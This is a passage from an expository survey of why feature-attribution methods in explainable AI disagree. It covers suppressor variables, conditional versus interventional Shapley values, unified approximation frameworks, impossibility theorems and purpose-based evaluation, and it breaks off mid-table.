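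The same problem affects linear models and other models that people consider interpretable without a separate explanation method. It also affects faithfulness metrics that delete features, such as pixel flipping.

Most of these failures occur because the methods examine only the function and the input. Suppose a restaurant bill $Y$ is the sum of the food $X_1$ and the drinks $X_2$, and the two amounts are independent. The best model is again $X_1 + X_2$, but now both features are informative. Without information about the data, such a method must treat the bill and the thermometer alike, so it cannot credit $X_2$ in the bill example without also crediting it in the thermometer example.

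Some methods do use that information. Pattern, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014 for linear models, relates the model's output to each feature separately. In both examples the output is uncorrelated with $X_2$, because the best model has removed exactly the noise that $X_2$ measures. Pattern therefore gives the suppressor no importance. Haufe and colleagues cite later extensions to non-linear models, which have the property under stated conditions.

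However, the statistical association property conflicts with at least one other formal requirement. In the thermometer model, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (0, 2) differ only in $X_2$, and the output rises from 0 to 2. The Sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues therefore requires a non-zero attribution for $X_2$, while the statistical association property requires zero. No method can satisfy both, although both are precise. Haufe and colleagues regard axioms like Sensitivity as sanity checks that leave correctness undefined, but a defender of Integrated Gradients could say the same about the statistical association property.

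### True to the model or true to the data

The main objection is that the statistical association property requires explanations to be true of the data, while many methods describe only the model. Changing the recorded thermometer error from 0 to 2 while leaving the reading alone does raise the model's output by 2, and the gradient correctly reflects this.

Haufe and colleagues write that the model in Example B is invariant to changes in $X_2$. This is true of changes in the world, because if the thermometer's error grows, the reading falls by the same amount and the output stays the same. But the output would change if only the recorded value of $X_2$ were changed, so a model can depend on a feature in one of these senses and not in the other.

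Researchers have had the same argument about the two versions of SHAP, which differ in how they treat missing features. The conditional version follows Lundberg and Lee's definition:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

The interventional version, which many implementations use, sets the known features by hand and so breaks their connection to the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right].$$

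Suppose the thermometer shows an average reading while its error is 2 degrees above average, so the true temperature is also 2 degrees above average. Suppose also that all quantities are normally distributed and measured from their averages. In the conditional version, knowing only the reading or only the error leaves the expected temperature at its average. Knowing both raises it by 2 degrees, so they share the credit equally, and the attributions are 1 for the reading and 1 for the error. In the interventional version, setting the error to 2 raises the expected output by 2 whether or not the reading is known, so the attributions are 0 for the reading and 2 for the error.

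Sarpong and Commey describe the dispute between the interventional and conditional versions of Shapley values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional version for almost every use, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur in practice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious drawbacks in both versions, including the conditional version's need for an extra model of how the features are related.

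Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each side is right about something different, interventional Shapley values about the model and conditional values about the data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health survey data on 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model, so interventional values gave it no importance. Conditional values gave it some, because it is correlated with features the model uses. Giving it importance would be a mistake in a description of the model's formula, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses substitutes for a forbidden feature.

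Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on two practical tasks. The first used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. The result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value is

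$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

with $\beta_i$ the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. This is exactly how much the model's score falls when the feature moves to its average. The test therefore shows that interventional values suit this question, but it would not persuade anyone who wanted an answer to another one.

For the second task, Chen and colleagues took gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

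Interventional values described the data much better when Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight across correlated features. This took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. How well a method describes the data can therefore depend on which model it explains, even when the target stays the same.

### Who needs the association

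Haufe and colleagues reply that people rarely want the truth about a model for its own sake. People want to check models and data for faults, make scientific discoveries or find out what to change in the world, and each of these purposes requires information about the data.

A radiologist may reject a cancer model because an explanation highlights tissue unrelated to cancer, even though the model is using that tissue to remove noise. A hiring model may put weight on sex because it exploits a link between sex and job performance, or because it is removing sex-related variation from another feature, and the weight alone does not show which. In an intensive care unit, a counterfactual explanation may list changes that would lower a patient's predicted risk of death, but some of those changes may not help the patient. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply such recommendations to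 the real-world outcome.

The reply is convincing for the intensive care unit and for most scientific research, where the model is only a means of studying something else. It does not cover every use, because a rejected loan applicant may simply want the bank to approve the loan, which depends on the model's output.

Haufe and colleagues mention a developer who wants to know which features a model actually uses in order to remove the rest. In Example A, a method with the statistical association property gives $X_2$ zero importance. A developer who removed $X_2$ for that reason would lower accuracy from 97% to 87%. The property is necessary for some common purposes, but it would be harmful for this one.

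### More than one truth about the data

Even users who want the truth about the data must specify which facts they want to know. Suppose two switches control a stairwell light, each is up or down at random, and the light is on when exactly one is up. Neither switch alone gives any information about the light, but together they determine it. A method that satisfied the statistical association property could not give either switch any credit, so it would miss this kind of interaction. This is awkward because Haufe and colleagues list the discovery of complex genetic interactions among people's hopes for explanation methods.

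Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that measuring features one at a time is not enough. They also show that conditional Shapley values, which do consider features together, can seriously mislead. In their example a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U ,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and $U$ is noise. With their numbers, a reading of 135 means a 66% chance of diabetes after an average breakfast ($C = 60$) and only 7% after a larger one ($C = 80$), because the food now accounts for more of the glucose. Conditional Shapley values therefore associate a big breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes. The calculation is correct, but a reader could easily conclude that the breakfast protects against the disease.

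Their alternative, cc-Shapley, measures what a feature reveals about the target when the other features have been set by intervention instead of observed:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)] .$$

It then averages these terms with the usual Shapley weights. Setting the glucose level by hand would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets no credit. In the thermometer case above, cc-Shapley gives (1, 0). The suppressor gets nothing, but the attributions no longer sum to the 2 degrees they are meant to explain, which violates the local accuracy that Lundberg and Lee required of SHAP. The method also needs a causal graph of the data, which researchers rarely have, and the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

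cc-Shapley does credit the two light switches, which breaks the statistical association property as originally worded. Martin and Haufe prove that the method gives zero to any feature with no open path to the target in the causal graph. That amounts to the original property only if every such path leaves a statistical trace, and the paths from the switches leave none when one looks at each switch alone. The improved method thus meets a looser criterion than the one Haufe and colleagues first proposed.

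Similar combinations occur in ordinary data. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) studied a model of house prices in which longitude and latitude had limited value alone but were highly predictive when combined with the other features. Closeness to the ocean was useful alone, but the coordinates could replace it. A single importance score mixes these effects, so the paper splits the score into a feature's own contribution, the effect of its interactions with other features and the effect of its overlap with them.

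### Comparison within a stated problem

Explanation methods are fairly easy to compare once the question is fixed. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor who has measured several biomarkers and may ask whether one is associated with a disease at all, whether it adds anything to all the others, or whether a particular group of others could replace it. They show that no single importance score can answer more than one of these questions.

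They apply this to 731 days of bicycle rental data, on which permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out rank the features differently. Leave-one-covariate-out retrains the model without a feature and measures the rise in error. If both models are optimal, a non-zero score shows that the feature adds information that the others don't provide. Permutation importance comes closer to measuring whether a feature is informative alone, but a non-zero score shows this only if the feature is independent of the others once the target is known. The thermometer's error violates that condition, which is why permutation importance gives it a non-zero score. The two bicycle rankings need not contradict each other, because they concern different questions.

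Researchers can directly compare methods that address the same question. To find out whether a feature is informative on its own, they can also train a model on only that feature. This requires a well-fitted model but not the independence condition, which Ewald and colleagues consider typically unrealistic. A researcher with correlated features therefore has a good reason to prefer this method to permutation importance, regardless of what either method's inventor thought an explanation was.

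These problems also divide the field differently from the paradigms of Mattioli and colleagues. Mattioli and colleagues class Shapley values as a realist method, but the method's conditional and interventional settings have different targets.

Haufe and colleagues accept that an explanation can be correct in several senses, and that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what its users wanted. They would rely instead on agreement among people from the relevant disciplines and professions. A formal definition therefore makes correctness relative to a stated problem. Pattern is better than the gradient for finding which measurements are associated with the temperature, and the gradient is better for finding which recorded value would alter the output if changed. Neither result provides a common scale for ranking the two methods overall.

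## The view that the methods answer different questions in a shared mathematical framework

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state a problem before designing a method for it. Han and colleagues instead started with eight existing methods and worked out which problem each one solves. If two methods solve different problems, their results can differ without either being wrong, just as a car's average speed can differ from its speed at the end of the trip. Han and colleagues also wrote the eight problems in a single mathematical form, so a reader can see exactly which choices separate any two methods.

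### One approximation problem with different settings

The starting point is LIME's idea of explaining a model by imitating it near one input. Let $f$ be the model, $x_0$ the input and $G$ a family of simple models, here linear ones. A random disturbance $\xi$ with distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ turns $x_0$ into another input, $x_\xi$. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest expected error:

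$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ sets the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ sets what counts as an error. Han and colleagues require a valid loss to average zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree throughout the neighbourhood. Four of the methods fit the framework as follows.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
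|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Slope of the output |
| Integrated Gradients | Points on the line from zero to the input | Slope of the output |
| Occlusion | The input with one feature removed | Drop in the output |
| Shapley values | The input with groups of features removed, under special weights | The output |

LIME differs from Shapley values only in its weights. SmoothGrad is the gradient method with noise that does not shrink. The other two methods are the gradient multiplied by the input and C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to features instead of removing them.

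The case of Integrated Gradients takes only a few lines to check. With a zero baseline, the neighbourhood consists of the points $\xi x_0$, with $\xi$ uniform between 0 and 1. The loss compares the linear model's weights $w$ with the slopes at those points:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\bigl\| x_0 \odot \nabla f(\xi x_0) - w \bigr\|^2 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The constant closest to a varying quantity in mean squared error is its average, so the best $w$ is $x_0 \odot \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(\xi x_0)]$, which is the Integrated Gradients formula. In the fire-alarm model, each smoke detector's 0.5 is therefore the single number that best fits all of its slopes along the line.

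For Shapley values, a variant that keeps $k$ of the $d$ features has a weight proportional to

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)} .$$

The weight is infinite when $k$ is 0 or $d$, so the linear model must be exact for the all-off and all-on states. The alarm's other six states have equal weight, and the best fit is again (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Even this fit is off by 0.5 whenever exactly one smoke detector is on.

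Occlusion fits the framework least well. Its loss compares the linear model with the drop in the output, and for the alarm that loss is zero when the weights are (0, 0, 0.3). But with those weights, the linear model gives 0 when only the first smoke detector is on, while the real score is 1. Occlusion therefore breaks the framework's condition on losses, and the eight methods are a little less unified than Han and colleagues suggest.

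### The no free lunch theorem and the rule for choosing

No linear model can match the alarm in every state. With the heat sensor off, the two smoke detectors have four possible states. In any linear model, the scores for "both on" and "both off" add up to the same total as the two scores for "one on". For the alarm, the first total is 1 and the second is 2. The model's errors across the four states must therefore add up to at least 1 in size, so at least one error is 0.25 or more.

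Han and colleagues call this smallest achievable worst-case error the distance between the model and the family of simple models:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f, g, x).$$

Their no free lunch theorem states that however well an explanation of an input $x_0$ fits its own neighbourhood, $x_0$ has another neighbourhood in which the explanation's largest error is at least $d(f,G)$. The proof takes this second neighbourhood to be the line from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation is furthest from the model. The largest error on that line is therefore the explanation's largest error over all inputs, which is never below $d(f,G)$ for any simple model.

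The gradient explanation of the alarm amounts to $1 + 0.3x_3$. It is very accurate close to the all-on state, but gives 1 in the all-off state, where the true score is 0. Integrated Gradients uses the line between those two states as its neighbourhood.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It concerns only the largest error, and it rules nothing out when the model is itself linear, because the distance is then zero. The neighbourhood where a method does badly may also be one that nobody cares about, so one method could still beat another in every neighbourhood that matters to a given user.

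In an experiment that supports this point in practice, Han and colleagues trained a neural network on World Health Organization data to predict life expectancy, then disturbed the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method ranks features well, disturbing those features should change the output little. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Shapley values, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The network and the explanations were the same in both tests, so which methods did best depended on the kind of disturbance.

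Han and colleagues choose among the methods using a rule they call model recovery. If the model is already simple enough to be its own explanation, the method should return that model. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return $w_i$. The other five fail because they return $w_i x_i$, the weight times the feature's value. Han and colleagues recommend the first three for continuous features, and LIME, Shapley values or occlusion for on/off features. For features with several discrete values, they would design a new method.

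Some failures under this rule are serious. For example, $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ is 0 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 0$, so a method that only replaces the feature with zero finds no effect at $x = 1$, even though the output is changing quickly there.

The failure of $w_i x_i$ is more debatable. Suppose a firm pays staff 1,000 dollars for each year of experience, and a new employee has none. The weight of 1,000 correctly gives what another year would add, and the product of 0 correctly gives what experience contributes to the employee's present pay. Han and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients would pass if it left out the multiplication by the input, but it would no longer describe contributions to the present output. Their rule therefore favours the question of how changing an input would affect the output over the question of what the input contributes now.

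### How methods share out an interaction

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, propose a second common language, called functional decomposition. It splits a model into a constant, a part for each feature alone, and a part for each group of features that interact:

$$f(x) = \sum_{u \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}} f_u(x_u).$$

With everything off as the reference, the alarm's formula is already in this form:

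$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.3\,x_3 - x_1x_2 .$$

At (1, 1, 1), the three single-feature parts are 1, 1 and 0.3, and the interaction $-x_1x_2$ is −1. The interaction is negative because a second smoke detector adds nothing to the first. Laberge and colleagues compare three methods that differ only in how they treat interactions.

| Method | Rule for interactions | Attribution for feature $i$ | Result for the alarm |
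|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Leave them out | $f_i$ | (1, 1, 0.3) |
| Shapley values | Split them equally | $\sum_{u \ni i} f_u / \lvert u \rvert$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) |
| Permutation importance, for one input | Charge them in full to every feature involved | $\sum_{u \ni i} f_u$ | (0, 0, 0.3) |

With a single reference input, the last row is the same as occlusion. LIME falls between the last two rows because it attributes between half and all of the interaction to each smoke detector, depending on the neighbourhood's width. All the methods give the heat sensor the same score, since it doesn't interact with the other inputs.

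The disagreement shrinks as the interaction weakens. If the term were $-c\,x_1x_2$, each smoke detector would receive $1$, $1 - c/2$ or $1 - c$ under the three rules. These values would differ for any positive $c$, but occlusion would rank the heat sensor first only if $c$ exceeded 0.7. Laberge and colleagues prove that, in general, the three methods agree whenever a model has no interactions.

They use the result to reduce disagreement by dividing the data into regions where the features interact less. One of their test models returns $x_0$ when $x_1$ is at least zero and $x_2$ otherwise. On the whole dataset, the three methods disagreed strongly about $x_1$. The decision-tree algorithm split the data at $x_1 = 0.02$, and the methods then agreed closely within each region. Splitting also increased agreement on six real datasets.

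Restricting the alarm example to states in which the first smoke detector is on also removes the interaction, and every method gives (0, 0, 0.3). However, those numbers no longer reflect the first detector's importance, because it never changes within the region. Similarly, $x_1$ determines which formula applies in the test model but has almost no importance inside either region. Laberge and colleagues therefore report the tree together with the regional explanations.

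They also argue that the three methods can be trusted only when all three agree, but this claim is too strong. Turning on a smoke detector raises an alarm's output by 1 if every other sensor is off, while turning it off when all the sensors are on leaves the output unchanged. Both results describe the alarm correctly, and a user may need either one.

Explanations can also differ when features don't interact. The thermometer model from the previous section adds its two features, but its conditional and interventional Shapley values differ because the features are correlated. Even for a model with one feature, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, the gradient and Integrated Gradients give different results at $x = 2$ because the function's slope changes between the baseline and that point. The theorem of Laberge and colleagues covers neither case.

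### Wider frameworks

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey trace these differences to five choices:

- **Value function:** what it means for a feature to be absent.
- **Reference:** what the input is compared with.
- **Path:** the route from the reference to the input.
- **Perturbation distribution:** which inputs count as nearby.
- **Conservation rule:** which quantity passes back through the network.

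The last choice brings in DeepLIFT and LRP, which Han and colleagues had to leave out. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Their survey covers only methods that divide a single output among input features, not counterfactuals or mechanistic interpretability.

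Zhang and colleagues extend the comparison to training data and the model's internal parts. They find the same techniques in all three areas.

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change items directly | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Average over groups | Shapley values | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Gradient | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
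| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Datamodels, for example, are built by retraining a model on many subsets of its data and fitting a linear formula that predicts the output from which examples were included. LIME fits the same kind of formula, but uses features instead of training examples.

The parallels are useful because both techniques and weaknesses carry over from one kind of method to another. Leave-one-out retraining misses interactions between training examples, just as occlusion misses interactions between features. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, deleting one may have little effect, just like removing one of the alarm's two smoke detectors.

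However, these methods do not all describe the same function. Feature attribution varies the input to a trained model, while data attribution varies the training set and therefore the model itself. A high score for a training example thus neither supports nor contradicts a high score for a pixel. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues helps researchers borrow techniques but does little to settle conflicts between results.

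### Why a correct answer can be useless for another question

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show how badly things can go when people use a method for the wrong question. Their theorems cover methods with two properties. One is completeness, measured here from the average output over a distribution $\mu$ of baseline inputs:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

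The other property is linearity, which means that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature receives the attribution it would receive if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Users often want to know how a small change in one feature would affect the output. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help, and a hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The user has to choose between them using only the attributions.

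The test's specificity is the lowest probability of a correct choice over all models for which the first hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest such probability over all models for which the second is true. If a user ignores the attributions and guesses at random, the two add up to 1. A coin toss, for example, gives 0.5 for each.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user asks about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with many different behaviours elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Under these assumptions, no test that uses only complete and linear attributions can guarantee a better result than guessing.

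An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \min(3x,\ 2 - x).$$

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1. At the input, however, $f_A$ is rising and $f_B$ is falling. A user who sees only the attribution must say "falling" with the same probability $p$ for both functions. The sensitivity is then at most $p$ and the specificity at most $1-p$, so their sum cannot exceed 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because adding functions of other features does not change this feature's attribution.

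The gradient is 1 for $f_A$ and −1 for $f_B$, so it answers the local question correctly. Like Integrated Gradients, though, it fails on the question the other method answers. The function $f_C(x) = 2 - x$ has the same slope as $f_B$ at the input, so the gradient alone cannot show a user that the output of $f_C$ falls by 1 between the baseline and the input while that of $f_B$ rises by 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials, which concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. A zero attribution does not justify that conclusion, because a model's output can be the same at two points and still change between them or around them.

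The theorem only requires that some bad model exist, so one could object that functions like $f_B$ are contrived. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the methods can also fail on average, both in theory for a class of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They do not show that SHAP is useless on every model, and most attribution methods are reliable for linear ones. The problem is what users infer from the numbers. The desired properties are compatible, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both, although Sarpong and Commey's summary of the result suggests that they conflict.

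Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model many times. To find out whether a watermark matters, for example, one can vary it and see whether the output changes. This supports the idea that methods have to match questions, but it also raises a problem for explanation methods, because once a user has a precise question about how a model responds, running the model may answer it better than any attribution.

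### Pluralism and idealised models

Philosophers have defended similar views without the mathematics. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, argues that there are four kinds of explanation, each with its own standards. Diagnostic explanations identify what inside a model led to a particular output. Expectation explanations describe how the model behaves in general. Explication explanations make the model's output understandable to people, and role explanations justify using the model in its social setting.

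Yao compares this to a patient who receives the wrong prescription. If the patient learns that the prescriber was a doctor, they know the doctor had the authority to prescribe, but not whether the doctor misjudged the case or used a faulty test. This kind of pluralism removes some conflicts. For example, an explanation that confuses patients may still be a good diagnosis of the model.

Yao's categories do not help with the conflict between the rows of the alarm table, because saliency maps (heat maps over an image), LIME and Shapley values are all in the same diagnostic category. Yao's underlying idea about causes is more useful. On this account, an explanation should identify what makes the difference to a stated contrast. Shapley values address the contrast in "Why 1.3 and not the all-off score?", while occlusion addresses a different one, "Why 1.3 and not the score with this sensor off?"

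Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, responds to a different objection, that methods like LIME only produce rationalisations. LIME's linear formula works quite differently from a neural network and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher replies that successful scientific models also misrepresent their subjects. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted. Biologists use a model of an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food.

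Fleisher argues that such idealisations help people understand complex systems by making a model simple enough to follow, flagging what makes no important difference by setting it to zero, and isolating one causal pattern among many. LIME does the same when it greys out most of a photograph and describes only what would happen to similar inputs.

If explanations are idealised models, two of them can differ and both be useful. Chemists, for example, use two models of molecular bonding with incompatible assumptions. Fleisher is more cautious about this step, and in his paper he treats disagreement between LIME and SHAP as a reason to worry that current methods are not producing well-supported models. In the abstract of his April 2023 talk, in the Central New York Humanities Corridor's *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, he promises only to "partially alleviate" the disagreement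 problem.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that a method can aim at idealisation and fail. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption made the calculation easier but put too much of the blame on farms, and it was abandoned. Unlike molecular interactions, which make almost no difference to a gas at low pressure, the distance that road pollution travels makes a large difference to who is responsible.

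Sullivan proposes tests to separate the two cases. One test removes any combination of the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the decision stays the same. Suppose the fire alarm's siren sounds when the score is above 0.5. Occlusion gives each smoke detector 0, and removing either one leaves the siren on. Removing both lowers the score to 0.3 and silences it. The occlusion numbers therefore fail the test if someone reads them as "the smoke detectors are irrelevant", although they correctly describe the effect of removing one detector at a time.

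Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies this test directly to LIME or SHAP, but thinks both are at risk of failing. In one earlier comparison, the best method's simplified model approached only 85% agreement with the original, and LIME often scored lower. Other researchers have built models whose most important feature LIME and SHAP fail to reveal. As one possible remedy, Sullivan considers using several methods together, as the chemists do. That would require a rule for weighing methods when they conflict, which Sullivan leaves for future work.

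### Where real conflict remains

The claim that methods answer different questions can be used to excuse selective reporting. Someone could run LIME on the alarm with several neighbourhood widths, report the most convenient ranking, and truthfully say that it answers some question. Stating the neighbourhood and the loss in advance removes most of the freedom to choose a ranking this way.

Some methods may not answer any question about the model. Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation from their framework because earlier theoretical work found that its heat maps do not depend on the model they are meant to explain. They also exclude DeepLIFT and LRP, but this does not necessarily mean that those methods fail. The two methods violate Sundararajan and colleagues' condition that networks with the same outputs should receive the same attributions, and someone studying a network's internal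 workings could reasonably reject that condition.

Methods can also give conflicting answers to the same question, in which case at least one is wrong. Two runs of LIME with identical settings may differ because each uses a different random sample of variants. Han and colleagues note that, as far as they know, LIME implementations do not check the fit on new variants, so an explanation can reflect chance features of the sample. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values from a sample, and an exact calculation can show how far off the estimate is.

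In these cases, one method can validate another, whatever their inventors believed about explanations. SmoothGrad uses gradients and C-LIME fits a linear model to outputs, but with the same Gaussian noise, their results converge as the number of samples grows. A large gap between them suggests too few samples or a programming error. Close agreement confirms that both have calculated the smoothed slope correctly, but the user may need to know something else.

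The mathematics alone does not determine which neighbourhood and loss to use, because that choice depends on what the person is trying to do. A safety inspector who asks whether the siren would still sound if one smoke detector failed needs the result of removing one detector. An engineer who wants to divide the rise in the score among the three sensors needs a method whose attributions add up to 1.3. Both can write their questions in the framework of Han and colleagues.

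## The view that explanations should be compared by how well they serve a purpose

A safety inspector and an engineer need different explanations of the same fire alarm, so some researchers compare explanations by how well they serve a purpose. They set a task, provide different explanations for it, and measure which ones help most. For example, a study could test whether a heat map or a written paragraph better helps a bank employee spot a stolen card, even though the two cannot directly contradict each other. The methods need not share a baseline or a theory of explanation. Even Mattioli and colleagues, who doubt most validation across paradigms, accept that user studies could evaluate methods from all four paradigms.

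### Purposes before methods

Freiesleben and König argue that every explanation method should serve at least one purpose, and complain that many new methods have no clear purpose. Researchers have no agreed definition of an explanation, so only a purpose connects a method to anything outside the mathematics. Freiesleben and König would discard a method if its inventors could not think of a situation in which it would help someone. They also object to a common kind of benchmark, which they call "advertisement space". Researchers define a property, optimise their own method for it, and then score rival methods that were built for other uses.

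Purposes can conflict even within one type of explanation. Suppose a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had been ten years younger. This counterfactual is useless to an applicant who wants to know what to do next, because nobody can become younger, but an applicant who suspects age discrimination needs it. Leaving age out would therefore make the explanation more useful to the first applicant but remove the information the second needs.

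On this view, the purpose determines the test, which may not involve people. If a method is meant to help developers debug models, researchers should watch developers use it. If it is meant to estimate some property of the data, a simulation can show how accurate it is. Freiesleben and König think human studies can show which explanations suit a particular person, but cannot settle what counts as an explanation. Researchers who didn't define that first would have unlimited candidates to test on people.

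Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, similarly conclude that "a method is good if it provides a (measurable) benefit". The benefit may be quite different for a patient, a radiologist and a developer. They reject the idea that a user study is the ultimate validation. Patients never see the tools that developers use to find faults before release, so their opinion of those tools is irrelevant. A trial with medical students could also misrepresent what expert radiologists would do.

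Biecek and Samek divide the field into BLUE XAI, which serves users and is concerned with trust, law and ethics, and RED XAI, which helps developers explore and debug models. They believe that researchers neglect RED XAI, partly because reviewers' demands for user studies make advanced developer tools hard to publish. They want benchmarks for these tools to help find methods that complement each other, rather than to choose a single best method.

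### How often researchers test for usefulness

To examine research practice, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) collected 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in each. They report this work in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*.

| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
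|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% |
| Show a concrete practical effect | 76% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Define its objective formally | 11% |
| Include a user study | 11% |

The figures are approximate. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but with so few checks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. Such errors could seriously distort the two 11% figures, though probably not enough to close the gap with 77%. The survey also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

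Moshkovitz and colleagues then surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, about 70% of them in academia. Fifteen (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 11.8% had run a user study, and 23.5% had not checked correctness. More respondents chose a method because it was easy to use (52.9%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

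Even so, 76.5% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond. They also note that earlier research found data scientists were enthusiastic about explanation tools they had misunderstood.

They propose a checklist of five questions for any explainability paper:

1. Does it define its goal precisely, including who the explanation is for?
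2. Could an experiment refute its claims?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete use?
5. Does it test the explanations with the intended users in the intended setting?

If such a trial is impractical, they would accept an automated metric, provided researchers have shown that it predicts how well people do the task. They keep faithfulness as a criterion because they consider it necessary for most purposes. One exception is when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output.

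Some researchers think present methods are too flawed to build foundations on. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations include goals and tests for future methods, and need not be theorems about existing ones. Others object that foundations take years, while new methods bring quick practical insights. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that sound principles will save more effort in the long run, but they give little support for this forecast.

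A better objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error, with theory following later. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could see their models' predictions improving, but explainability researchers have no such signal. Their answer is convincing because trial and error only works if people can tell when an attempt has failed.

In the blog post *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) hopes the field will have an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-classification contest that computer vision researchers accepted as a measure of progress. But the paper the post discusses does not advocate a universal benchmark for trials with people, because tasks and users vary too much. A contest could show which method was best for the chosen task, but researchers with other purposes could fairly ignore the result.

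### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers can compare almost any type of explanation by how well it helps someone predict a model's answers. The person sees the model's answer to one question, with or without an explanation, and predicts its answer to another. Researchers call an explanation's value for this task simulatability. Early trials used people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that such trials are hard to scale up, and many researchers now use a language model instead.

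In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured feature attributions and models' own explanations on the same scale. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A predictor, GPT-5-mini, then tried to guess each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The trial used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, compared with the same task without an explanation.

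| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
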